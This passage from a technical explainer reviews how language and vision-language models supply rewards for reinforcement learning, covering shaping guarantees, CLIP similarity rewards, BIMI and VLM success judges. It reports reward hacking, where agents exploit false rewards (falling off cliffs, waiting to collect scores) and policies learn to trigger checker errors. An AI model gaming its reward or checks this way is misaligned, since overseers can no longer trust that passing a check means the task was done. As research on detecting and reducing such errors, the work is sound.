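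The method filters out noise but leaves most bias in place. If a language model ranks a pair wrongly in nine answers out of ten, the formula gives −2.2, a large penalty for a good move. A constant overestimate of every state is the exception because it cancels in the difference, a property that also helps with progress scores from video.

How much this matters depends on the language model. In the same grid world, GPT-4 ranked 99% of pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 90%, Mixtral 60% and Llama-3 8B 58%. Agents generally learned faster from score differences than from the scores themselves when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B ranked each pair once. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no agent learned the tasks with locked doors. Asking Mixtral five times improved learning in all four environments where Lin and colleagues tried it, so some of its errors must have varied between answers.

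A consistent error in the model's opinions can make training worse, as in the tests on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. The robot should move forward without falling, so the prompt asked which of two states had the better speed. Agents trained on score differences from Mixtral and Llama-3 8B did worse than agents trained on the raw scores. Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker models rewarded going ever faster, whether or not the robot could stay upright.

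Although they call σ a potential function, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these agents. The language model's score was their only reward, apart from a small penalty for each step or, in one task, for the force used. The formula also omits γ. Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of reward led to reward hacking unless they added a penalty or discounted later rewards. Score differences were less sensitive to the size of the penalty, which is useful in practice but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

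### Turning a plan into a potential

The potential Φ can come from a plan instead of from scores for individual states. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) had a language model solve a simplified version of each task. In the longer tasks, the plan was a list of sub-goals, and Φ was the number the agent had achieved. Picking up a key then adds γ to the reward, dropping it subtracts 1, and holding it subtracts a small amount at each step. A plain bonus for holding the key would reward an agent that never opened the door.

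In the shorter tasks, the language model had to list every turn and step. Across four models and three small grid worlds, only two of the twelve combinations produced a valid plan. Bhambri and colleagues then added a verifier, a program that rejects impossible actions and prompts the model again. With it, all four models solved the empty grid, but only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. The others kept producing actions that were possible but useless, which the verifier could not detect.

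The verifier sometimes reduced the share of sub-goals that plans covered. In a household task, Claude Haiku's plans covered all the sub-goals when it wrote the plan all at once, but only 47% on average when it proposed one step at a time for the verifier to check. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models are better at writing a whole plan than at writing its steps separately.

Agents learned faster with complete plans in most tasks, and the gain was largest in DoorKey. Incomplete lists of sub-goals also helped, even when the agent was rewarded for only one of the four or five, but incomplete plans made of single movements did not. This is probably because a correct first sub-goal is useful wherever the agent starts, while half a list of movements leaves the agent partway through the task with no further guidance.

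These experiments keep the task reward, so they come closer to meeting the conditions of the theorem. But the formula for sub-goals, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), again omits γ. A designer who uses it in a task with discounting should change it to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

### A guarantee for language-model scores

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, set out to show that the theorem covers a language model's scores, however wrong they are. In their design, the language model writes a list of sub-goals and rates the agent's progress on the current one, g, from 0 to 1. That rating, multiplied by a constant c, is the potential Φ(s, g). The agent receives the task reward plus

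F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Their proposition is that the best policies remain the best if the potential Φ is bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the language model's outputs are malformed or out of range. A model that rates the same state differently on each visit also doesn't define a single potential, but a designer can avoid this by storing each state's score.

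The guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not cover *Text2Reward* and *Eureka*, the two systems in which GPT-4 writes reward code. The generated code can take any form, so a bad reward can change which policy is best. This doesn't mean that those rewards are usually bad, and *Eureka* has a separate safeguard in its fitness function.

The proposition has a gap where the agent moves from one sub-goal to the next. Suppose it has just picked up the key. The last shaping reward contains γΦ(s′, "pick up the key"), but the next one subtracts Φ(s′, "open the door"). These values differ, so they don't cancel. If c is 1 and the ratings are 1 and 0, an agent that finishes the sub-goal early in the episode keeps a bonus of nearly 1, which is about the same as DoorKey's reward for reaching the goal.

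This would be harmless if every sub-goal were necessary. However, when Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on 20 grid-world tasks, its plans averaged 8 sub-goals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the hand-written plans. An agent could collect a bonus for each of these detours. The repair is to use the new sub-goal g′ in the first term:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

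The sum then cancels across the change as well.

Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the proposition numerically in a task with three states. The best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the task reward. They report that the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when Φ was 1 everywhere. This is 0.90 + 0.81 − 1, so the final state must have kept its potential of 1. With a final potential of zero, the value would have been −0.10. Failing to set the final potential to zero did not change the best policy in this small task, but it reverses the choice between two goals in Grześ's example.

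Their one training experiment did not test shaping. They switched it off by setting c to 0, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent with sub-goals succeeded 9.3% of the time and an ordinary agent 28.1%, with three runs of each and wide error ranges. The agent with sub-goals never moved past its first sub-goal in any run. The plans contained phrases such as "Turn left to face east again", but the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "unlock the door".

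### When the language model corrects people

People who give rewards have biases too, and Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used a language model to correct those biases. In their main task, the agent had to keep its speed up on a simulated motorway without crashing. Each step received a score that was added to the task reward. Mistral 7B, a small open model, read a description of the step together with the score, judged whether the score was biased, and replaced it if so. In one example, the model changed the score for a step that ended in a collision from 4.0 to −1.5.

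Nazir and Banerjee simulated all human participants with three sets of rules, one balanced and two biased. The aggressive rules, for instance, reward changing lanes and accelerating when a collision is possible. The table gives the average reward per episode. In Reacher, the robot-arm task, all rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the added score | Motorway | Reacher |
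|---|---|---|
| Balanced rules | 28.472 | −38.210 |
| Aggressive rules | 5.863 | −80.336 |
| Reckless rules | 1.840 | −30.009 |
| Language model alone | 28.472 | −11.637 |
| Aggressive rules, corrected by the language model | 28.472 | −12.164 |

On the motorway, the correction undid all the damage from the aggressive rules. But the language model did just as well without the simulated human feedback, and slightly better in Reacher, so the results don't show that the feedback helped. The balanced rules are also a doubtful standard, since the reckless ones did better in Reacher.

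Nothing in this system checks the language model, though its input includes the task reward and whether the car crashed, which gives it some grounding. If the model regularly labels necessary lane changes as reckless, it will override a person who scored those steps correctly, and the agent will learn from the error. The corrected score is also a plain bonus rather than a difference in potential, so a repeated error can change which policy is best.

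Nazir and Banerjee could have measured such errors directly, because their rules provide a balanced and an aggressive score for every step. A designer can run the same test before training. The designer would give the language model both scores for a few hundred steps with known outcomes, without saying which is which, and count how often it changes a good score and how often it accepts a bad one.

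## Scoring behaviour by how closely images match the instruction

The reward functions described so far use simulator variables or written descriptions of a state. A robot that has only a camera needs a reward computed from images. The simplest method is to measure how closely the current image matches the instruction.

### From an image to a reward

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the content of an image or a text. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained both networks on captioned images so that an image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions.

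*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The first is large when a drawer is wide open, and the second is positive for the middle drawer and negative for the upper one. The instruction "the middle drawer is open" has the embedding (4, 1).

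| Picture | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer fully open | (4, 1) | 1.00 |
| Upper drawer fully open | (4, −1) | 0.88 |
| Middle drawer partly open | (1, 1) | 0.86 |

In a simplified example where each number in an embedding has a clear meaning, a robot that has opened the wrong drawer can score higher than one partway through opening the right one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with less clear meanings, but the same error can happen whenever two outcomes share most of their features.

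To use CLIP as a reward, a program embeds the instruction once, embeds the camera image after every action, and gives the agent the cosine similarity of the two. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but *ReCAST* (2026), which used CLIP to reward image generators, reports that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so their similarities fall in a narrow positive band. The lowest score in its tests was 0.26. An agent trained on such scores gets a positive reward at every step, whatever it does, and only slightly more for good behaviour.

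### The early successes

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with CLIP as its only reward. Each task was a single phrase, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One person judged videos of the robot, counting an attempt as successful if it held the pose for at least half the time. The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may have made standing on one leg impossible.

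The robot learned to kneel in every attempt when the rewards came from the largest public version of CLIP, but never with three smaller versions. Yet the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly as the models grew, so a designer could not have used that agreement to predict the model size at which training would begin to work.

Realistic images also helped. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and then adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so its scores are less reliable for abstract graphics.

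Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a correction that uses a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", as a baseline. Let b, g and s be the embeddings of the baseline, the goal and the current image, all scaled to length 1. The direction from b to g represents what the word "kneeling" adds. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²,

where p is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. If α is 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. If α is 1, only the position along the line counts, and a change in the background that moves s sideways has no effect. Values in between usually worked best, because the line may leave out something relevant.

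In the kneeling task, the correction brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models. The eight-pose experiments did not use it. The correction can't remove an error that lies along the line, so if CLIP places a crouching robot too close to "kneeling" in that direction, the corrected reward will still be too high.

At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the image with a list of possible goals instead of a baseline. They turned the similarities into probabilities:

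P(goal) = exp(similarity to goal / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all listed goals)

If this probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. A small τ magnifies the differences within the narrow band. For example, if three goals have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 and τ is 0.01, the first gets a probability of 0.88. The probability also depends on which goals are listed. If the list doesn't include "the upper drawer is open", a picture of the open upper drawer may still match "the middle drawer is open" better than any other goal on it.

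Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. The ground-truth reward rose with the CLIP reward, though a systematic gap remained between them. They saw no reward hacking, which they defined as the ground-truth reward falling while the CLIP reward kept rising, within their training budget, but longer training might have produced it. The prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions that describe pictures, not on commands.

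### Losing to curiosity

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues tested similarity rewards on three longer tasks: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys; Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; and a MiniGrid task of touching several objects in a set order. The agent received a list of written instructions. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the current frame with the current instruction, and another, ELLM-, compared a short stretch of video with it. Both used a version of CLIP trained further on expert play.

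The competing reward, DEIR, encourages *curiosity* by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it doesn't use the instructions. In MiniGrid, agents scored 55.5 with DEIR, 24.9 with no added reward, 19.4 with ELLM- and 12.4 with Pixl2R. The score combines the success rates on all the instructions. Similarity rewards also did much worse than no added reward in Crafter, and slightly worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

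Part of the problem was how the agent collected these rewards. At every step where the similarity exceeded a threshold, the agent received that similarity as its reward. Once the rewards for an instruction totalled 2, the program moved on to the next instruction. If a scene scored 0.5 and passed the threshold, an agent could "complete" the instruction by standing still for four steps.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. In Crafter, about 98% of the test pairs that the reward models accepted were correct, yet agents trained with these models did badly. The models had learned from examples of expert play, but a learning agent does many things that no expert would do.

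ELLM- is a variant of ELLM, a method that had looked much more successful. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest goals in Crafter, such as "chop tree". The agent earned a reward when a caption of what it had just done was similar enough to a suggestion. It unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that sought only novelty. Huang and colleagues attribute this success to a simplified environment, in which the method used the game's internal state and ready-made actions, and report that in the original game the agent did no better than agents with only a curiosity reward.

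This criticism is partly right. Du and colleagues made choosing actions harder by increasing their number from 17 to 260, including nonsense such as drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to defeat and a crafting table require fewer materials, but undoing these two changes did not alter the ranking of the methods. More importantly, they simplified the task by using captions from the simulator, which were always correct, so ELLM compared two short texts and never had to interpret an image. When they used a captioner trained on images instead, it had a high false positive rate, and performance fell but remained fairly good. Even then, they applied it only to actions that had succeeded in the game. Huang and colleagues replaced the language model's suggestions with fixed instructions, so their experiments did not test the whole method either.

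### Similar words and missing steps

Huang and colleagues trace the false rewards to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. The first, *state entanglement*, is that similarity can be high for texts that share most of their words but describe different outcomes, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The second, *composition insensitivity*, is that similarity responds weakly to the order of events and to missing steps. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score just for picking up the tool.

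The test for these weaknesses used correct pairs of videos and instructions, with one half of each pair altered. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Alteration | Video | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Climbing down the ladder, played backwards | "Climb down the ladder" |
| Negated | Climbing down the ladder | "Do not climb down the ladder" |
| Swapped | Taking the key, then climbing down | "Climb down the ladder, then take the key" |
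| Truncated | Climbing down the ladder | "Climb down the ladder, then take the key" |

None of these videos fulfils its instruction, but the reward models gave such video-instruction pairs high scores, even though Huang and colleagues had included similar altered pairs as wrong examples in training. Pixl2R could not have detected the order of events in any case, because it used only one frame.

The agents exploited these errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, they received rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs, and tended to repeat easy actions such as moving in the right direction. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because its abstract shapes look nothing like CLIP's training pictures.

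### Why false positives might do more harm

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are worse than false negatives because false positives lead to overestimated state values. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If an agent has fixed a machine and is 20 steps from the goal, its state is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If it has only picked up a tool and still needs 60 steps, its state is worth about 0.55. A reward model that wrongly counts the repair as done overestimates the value of this second state by 0.27.

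The mathematics comes from Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent that receives a guess h(s) of every state's value and learns from

reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount factor λγ.

The agent ignores the guess h when λ is 1, and when λ is 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything later. The loss caused by a wrong guess has an upper limit with two parts. The first adds up how far h falls below the true value along the best policy's route, and the second adds up how far h exceeds the best achievable value under the changed reward, along the route the agent takes.

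This is why the two errors might differ. The best policy's route is fixed, so underestimates add a fixed amount. But training draws the agent towards overrated states, and the more often it visits them, the larger the other part becomes. That part can't increase the limit if, in every state, some action satisfies

r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s), averaged over the possible next states.

Huang and colleagues call such a guess pessimistic and show that a single overestimate can break the condition.

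The argument assumes that the task gives a reward only at the goal and that definite states show when the agent has fulfilled an instruction. It also compares upper limits, but a higher limit doesn't prove that learning will be slower.

Underestimates can break the condition too. If h is correctly 0.5 in one state but wrongly 0 in every state that can follow, and r is 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5. Overestimating every state by the same amount adds the same reward to every step, which changes nothing in a task that never ends. The effect of h depends on how it ranks the states. In an example with ten squares, Cheng and colleagues set h to zero everywhere and λ to 0.5, and the agent ended up with a short-sighted policy instead of the best one. The formal construction of h in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* multiplies the true value by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can never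 produce the overestimates that the argument is about.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

The evidence from experiments is stronger. To separate the effect of false positives from CLIP's other faults, Huang and colleagues wrote simulated reward models that read the agent's position from the game. The perfect model gave rewards only for reaching the right places in the right order. Another also gave small rewards near those places, and a third gave rewards for reaching the places in any order. The curiosity reward here was RND, which rewards situations that a network predicts badly. Learning speed is the area under the reward curve, so higher is better.

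| Added rewards | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Perfect instructions | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| Curiosity and perfect instructions | 0.608 | 100% |
| Curiosity and rewards for coming near | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The agent that could collect rewards in any order kept trying to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Agents rewarded for getting close to a target fell off cliffs more often, because a fall could bring them near one.

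Even perfect rewards had a drawback, because rewarding agents for following instructions also rewards them for following any bad advice in those instructions. The instructions led agents down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the agent with only curiosity found a short cut by jumping straight to a rope.

Huang and colleagues treat the curiosity-only agent as the extreme case of false negatives, since it never receives a reward for following instructions. It did far better than the agents with false positives. This shows only that missing rewards do little harm when the agent has another way to learn. For an agent without curiosity, removing the perfect instruction rewards reduced success from 100% to 0%.

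Another test either removed the rewards from x% of the target states or added false rewards of 0.1 to x% of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the amounts are hard to compare. If a map has 1,000 locations and 10 targets worth 1 each, setting x to 10 either removes one reward of 1 or adds 100 false rewards of 0.1, which total 10.

Research on language models suggests that the repetition of an error matters more than its direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers a checker that wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones. On average, good answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ and bad ones ρ⁺, so the difference that drives learning is

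J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

An increase in either error rate lowers J by the same amount. In coding tasks with random errors, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best score of 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates reversed. These were single runs, and the paper finds no general reason to prefer one error over the other. False positives did more harm in the early robot experiment with randomly flipped rewards, so which error is worse probably depends on the task and the training method. The errors of cosine similarity, however, are largely systematic, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to trigger such errors.

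### BIMI

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BIMI (short for "binary mutual information"), changes how the agent collects the reward and leaves the embeddings alone.

1. Collect correct pairs of videos and instructions, compute their similarities, and set a threshold that 90% of them pass. (The printed pseudocode takes the 90% quantile of these scores, which only about 10% would pass. Anyone rebuilding the method should use the 10% quantile.)

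2. Give a reward only when the similarity reaches the threshold, and only once. Then move to the next instruction, so the agent can't collect more by waiting.

3. Reduce rewards that come too easily. From the previous round of training, compute p, the share of steps at which the instruction appeared fulfilled. The reward is then 1 − p. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold at 60% of steps, it earns only 0.4, while an instruction that passes at 2% of steps earns 0.98.

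The subtraction is a simplified form of *mutual information*, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it is following. A signal that is almost always on reveals very little about the instruction.

The table gives the scores with Pixl2R.

| Added rewards | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
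| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, one-time threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BIMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BIMI tripled the score in MiniGrid compared with plain similarity, but on its own it did not beat curiosity in any of the three games. Combining BIMI with curiosity was clearly better than curiosity alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the score by about half. In MiniGrid, the difference was about the size of the error range. The results with ELLM- followed the same pattern.

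In Crafter, every agent with instruction rewards did worse than the agent with no added reward. The fixed list of instructions did not cover situations such as a zombie attack. Subtracting p made the results worse, because BIMI reduces the reward for frequent success, and a player has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive.

BIMI also doesn't guarantee a limit on how many failures the reward model accepts, because its threshold comes only from correct examples. The threshold limits only how many successes the model misses. If opening the upper drawer scores above the threshold for "open the middle drawer", the robot still gets nearly the full reward, at least until it has opened the wrong drawer often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They also acknowledge that rewarding a partly correct attempt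 can sometimes help exploration.

### Attempts to repair the embeddings

Other researchers have tried to improve the measure of similarity between images and instructions. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjusted the embeddings during training. They also had the agent take turns with a second agent that learned only from the task reward, which helped the first escape misleading rewards.

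Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *MARVL* that BIMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem", but they did not test it. They found that CLIP's embeddings of robot images grouped by camera angle rather than by task, so they trained the image network on 500 pictures to separate the scene from the viewpoint. MARVL also divides each task into stages and gives most weight to changes in the direction from the stage's starting image to its target image, much as the baseline correction does with text. Finally, it bases its threshold on the scores of a still unskilled agent, taken from the first 10,000 steps, whereas BIMI bases its threshold on what a correct attempt scores.

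On eight simulated manipulation tasks, MARVL had higher success rates than FuRL and the other similarity methods, and it matched or beat hand-written rewards on several. The agents also received the ground-truth reward for finishing, so these results don't show that MARVL's scores would be safe as the only reward. The extra pictures may explain part of the advantage. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) compared several similarity methods using the same network and training data. The best was a simple method that only trained the model to place an example closer to a match than to a mismatch.

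Another approach asks a vision-language model to rate the behaviour in words instead of using a similarity score. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a reward learned from such ratings beat all the alternatives, including similarity scores, on six of seven tasks.

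## Asking a vision-language model whether the task succeeded

A designer can show a VLM a video of an attempt and ask whether the robot followed the instruction, instead of computing a similarity. The VLM can in principle detect a missing step or use of the wrong drawer, but early in training, when failures far outnumber successes, most of its rewards can still go to failed attempts.

Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 20% of failures will reward 9 successes and 18 failures. It is right about 81 of the 100 attempts, yet two thirds of its rewards are false. In general, if a share s of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share T of the successes and F of the failures, the share of rewards that go to real successes is

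sT / (sT + (1 − s)F).

With the same judge, this share rises from 33% to 82% once half the attempts succeed.

If the judge accepts failures at random, a success still earns more than a failure, on average 0.9 against 0.2. But if the judge is biased, a policy that always fails can earn more than one that sometimes succeeds. Suppose the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one in 30 of the 90 failures, and the judge gave all 18 false rewards to those attempts. A policy that always opens the upper drawer then earns 0.6 on average, while one that opens the middle drawer half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.45.

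### How accurate the judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. The recordings come from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 with simulated ones. About three quarters of the failures happened by accident during normal operation. Many earlier tests used failures that researchers had staged or produced by editing, and a model may learn to recognise the edited ones by traces of the editing.

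The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving the same answer every time. Ordinary accuracy can make such a model look good when one outcome is much more common. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set of recordings of which 79.7% were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

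The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. If it recognised 77% of successes and 77% of failures, it would reward about 8 successes and 21 failures in the example above. The next table shows how much the results varied by source. The easier source contains staged errors in grasping and placing objects, and the assembly source contains tasks such as inserting parts into a board.

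| Model | All sources | Staged errors | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

No model scored above 0.60 on assembly in this comparison, though later runs with cropped images reached 0.63. Only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully inserted or a gripper has closed on a part. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models do well when they can judge the outcome by which object moved, and badly when it depends on physical contact. They based this partly on reading individual errors, because the sources have no common way of classifying failures. Some of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might reveal contact better than video, but the models received only images.

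All five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two were lower by only 0.003 or less. The test did not include the most capable models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so 0.77 is not an upper limit for current models.

### The lean toward success

To see how these errors arise, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it. The model often identified the doubtful point but accepted the attempt anyway. In one case, its reasoning left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the edge, yet it called the attempt a success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported that the apple was visible in the bowl. In a third, the gripper seemed to hold some grapes when seen from one camera, and the model accepted the attempt even though two other cameras showed the grapes on the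 table.

These examples cover a small share of one model's errors, chosen without a fixed procedure, so they don't show how common the bias is. Not all models have it. RoboFAC-7B and another specialised model classified almost everything as a failure.

Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464 characters). Hard cases probably lead to both more reasoning and more errors, so this comparison doesn't show how reasoning for longer about the same video would affect Gemma's accuracy.

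Combining models helped very little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Voting had seemed like it might cancel many errors, because the sets of attempts that two models got wrong overlapped by only 28% on average.

Cropping the video did somewhat better. A model first receives four frames and the instruction, then draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the task succeeded. The judge receives only that region from each fixed camera. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

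Cropping had uneven effects. Accuracy rose by 11 points on one simulated source with a wide view and small objects, but fell by 4 points or more on two others. On assembly, it rose from 0.567 to 0.591. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image gave a smaller gain. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, but it can't add details of physical contact that the camera did not capture.

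### Requiring a more confident "yes"

Before a VLM answers yes or no, it computes a probability for each answer. A designer can make the judge stricter by requiring a high probability of "yes". In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) accepted an attempt only if this probability was above 0.8. They compared this rule with the model's direct answers on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

| Rule | Successes accepted (of 22) | Failures accepted (of 18) |
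|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 | 8 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 2 |

The stricter rule removed six of the eight false positives, but it also rejected a third of the successes previously accepted. At these rates, a robot that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts would be rewarded for about 5 successes and 10 failures, instead of 7 successes and 40 failures.

The sample is too small to show how large the benefit is. The rule rejected 11 of the 23 attempts that the model had accepted. Eleven picked at random from those 23 would include at least six of the eight failures about 7% of the time. Guo and colleagues had also trained the judge on labelled attempts by their own robot, so the threshold may work differently with a model without that training.

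Guo and colleagues used the judge to select successful attempts from videos generated by another model, and trained the policy to imitate them. A strict threshold makes the judge miss some successes, but this does little harm here because the video model can generate more attempts. It does more harm on a real robot, where each attempt takes time. After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 75.2% when it was trained only on successful real attempts. They did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution to this gain is unknown.

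A threshold also can't remove a failure that the model is sure was a success. If the task is to open the middle drawer, and the model gives that a 0.90 probability of success but gives opening the upper drawer 0.95, any threshold that excludes the upper drawer also excludes the middle one.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses a similar probability as the reward itself. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The reward at time t is

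r_t = log P("True" | the video up to time t, the instruction).

The logarithm makes differences between high probabilities small. If the model assigns a 0.90 probability of success to a failed attempt and 0.95 to a successful one, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.05, so succeeding earns the agent little extra reward.

The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Hugging Face's *TOPReward* documentation lists an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as the default. TOPReward's results were weaker with Gemini, possibly because Google's interface puts every request into a chat format.

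### Shuffling the frames

A vision-language model asked to estimate progress throughout a video can output rising numbers without examining the frames, because most videos of a task show steady progress. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) describes Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prevents this by shuffling the frames.

The model receives the instruction, the first frame of the attempt and the other frames in random order. It estimates the percentage of the task completed in each frame, and a program puts the estimates back in the original order. Suppose the model sees frames 4, 2, 5 and 3 and answers 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the original order, the estimates are 50, 100, 25 and 75, which don't look like steady progress. The prompt can also include frames from other attempts with their correct percentages.

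The first frame stays in place because it shows the model where the robot started. Otherwise, the model might not be able to distinguish a drawer opening from the same drawer closing, since both videos could contain the same set of frames.

Shuffling removes only the bias that comes from the order of the frames. If the final picture of the upper drawer looks like success, it will still look like success after shuffling. Shuffling also discards useful information in tasks where the steps must happen in a particular order.

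*From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested GVL by training policies in four simulated tasks, using GVL's estimate for the last frame as the reward. The policies made some progress on a few tasks but did much worse than policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The researchers had shortened GVL's prompt and removed its written descriptions of the frames, so the original version might perform differently.

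### Stating what success looks like first

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied the bias toward success, which they call agreement bias, in about 1,300 attempts by computer agents. The agents had to complete tasks on websites or in desktop programs, such as finding the cheapest product of a certain kind. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer determined whether each attempt had really succeeded.

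Their correction, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two requests.

1. The model sees the task and the starting screen, but not what the agent did. It describes what a good attempt should involve.

2. The model sees the full attempt together with its own description, and judges whether the agent succeeded.

The order matters because a model that sees the attempt first tends to justify the agent's behaviour. In one example, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for it and bought the first result, and the ordinary judge accepted this. A description written beforehand would include sorting by price or comparing the options, which makes the missing step easier to notice.

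Andrade and colleagues compared this with other ways of improving a judge. The table gives the percentages of successes and failures that the judge recognised.

| Method | Websites: successes | Websites: failures | Desktop: successes | Desktop: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the answer | 90 | 47 | 97 | 63 |
| Majority vote over several answers | 92 | 48 | 97 | 62 |
| The model's built-in reasoning mode | 90 | 55 | 95 | 73 |
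| Two-step judgement | 84 | 71 | 92 | 81 |
| Two steps with the reasoning mode | 86 | 70 | 91 | 86 |

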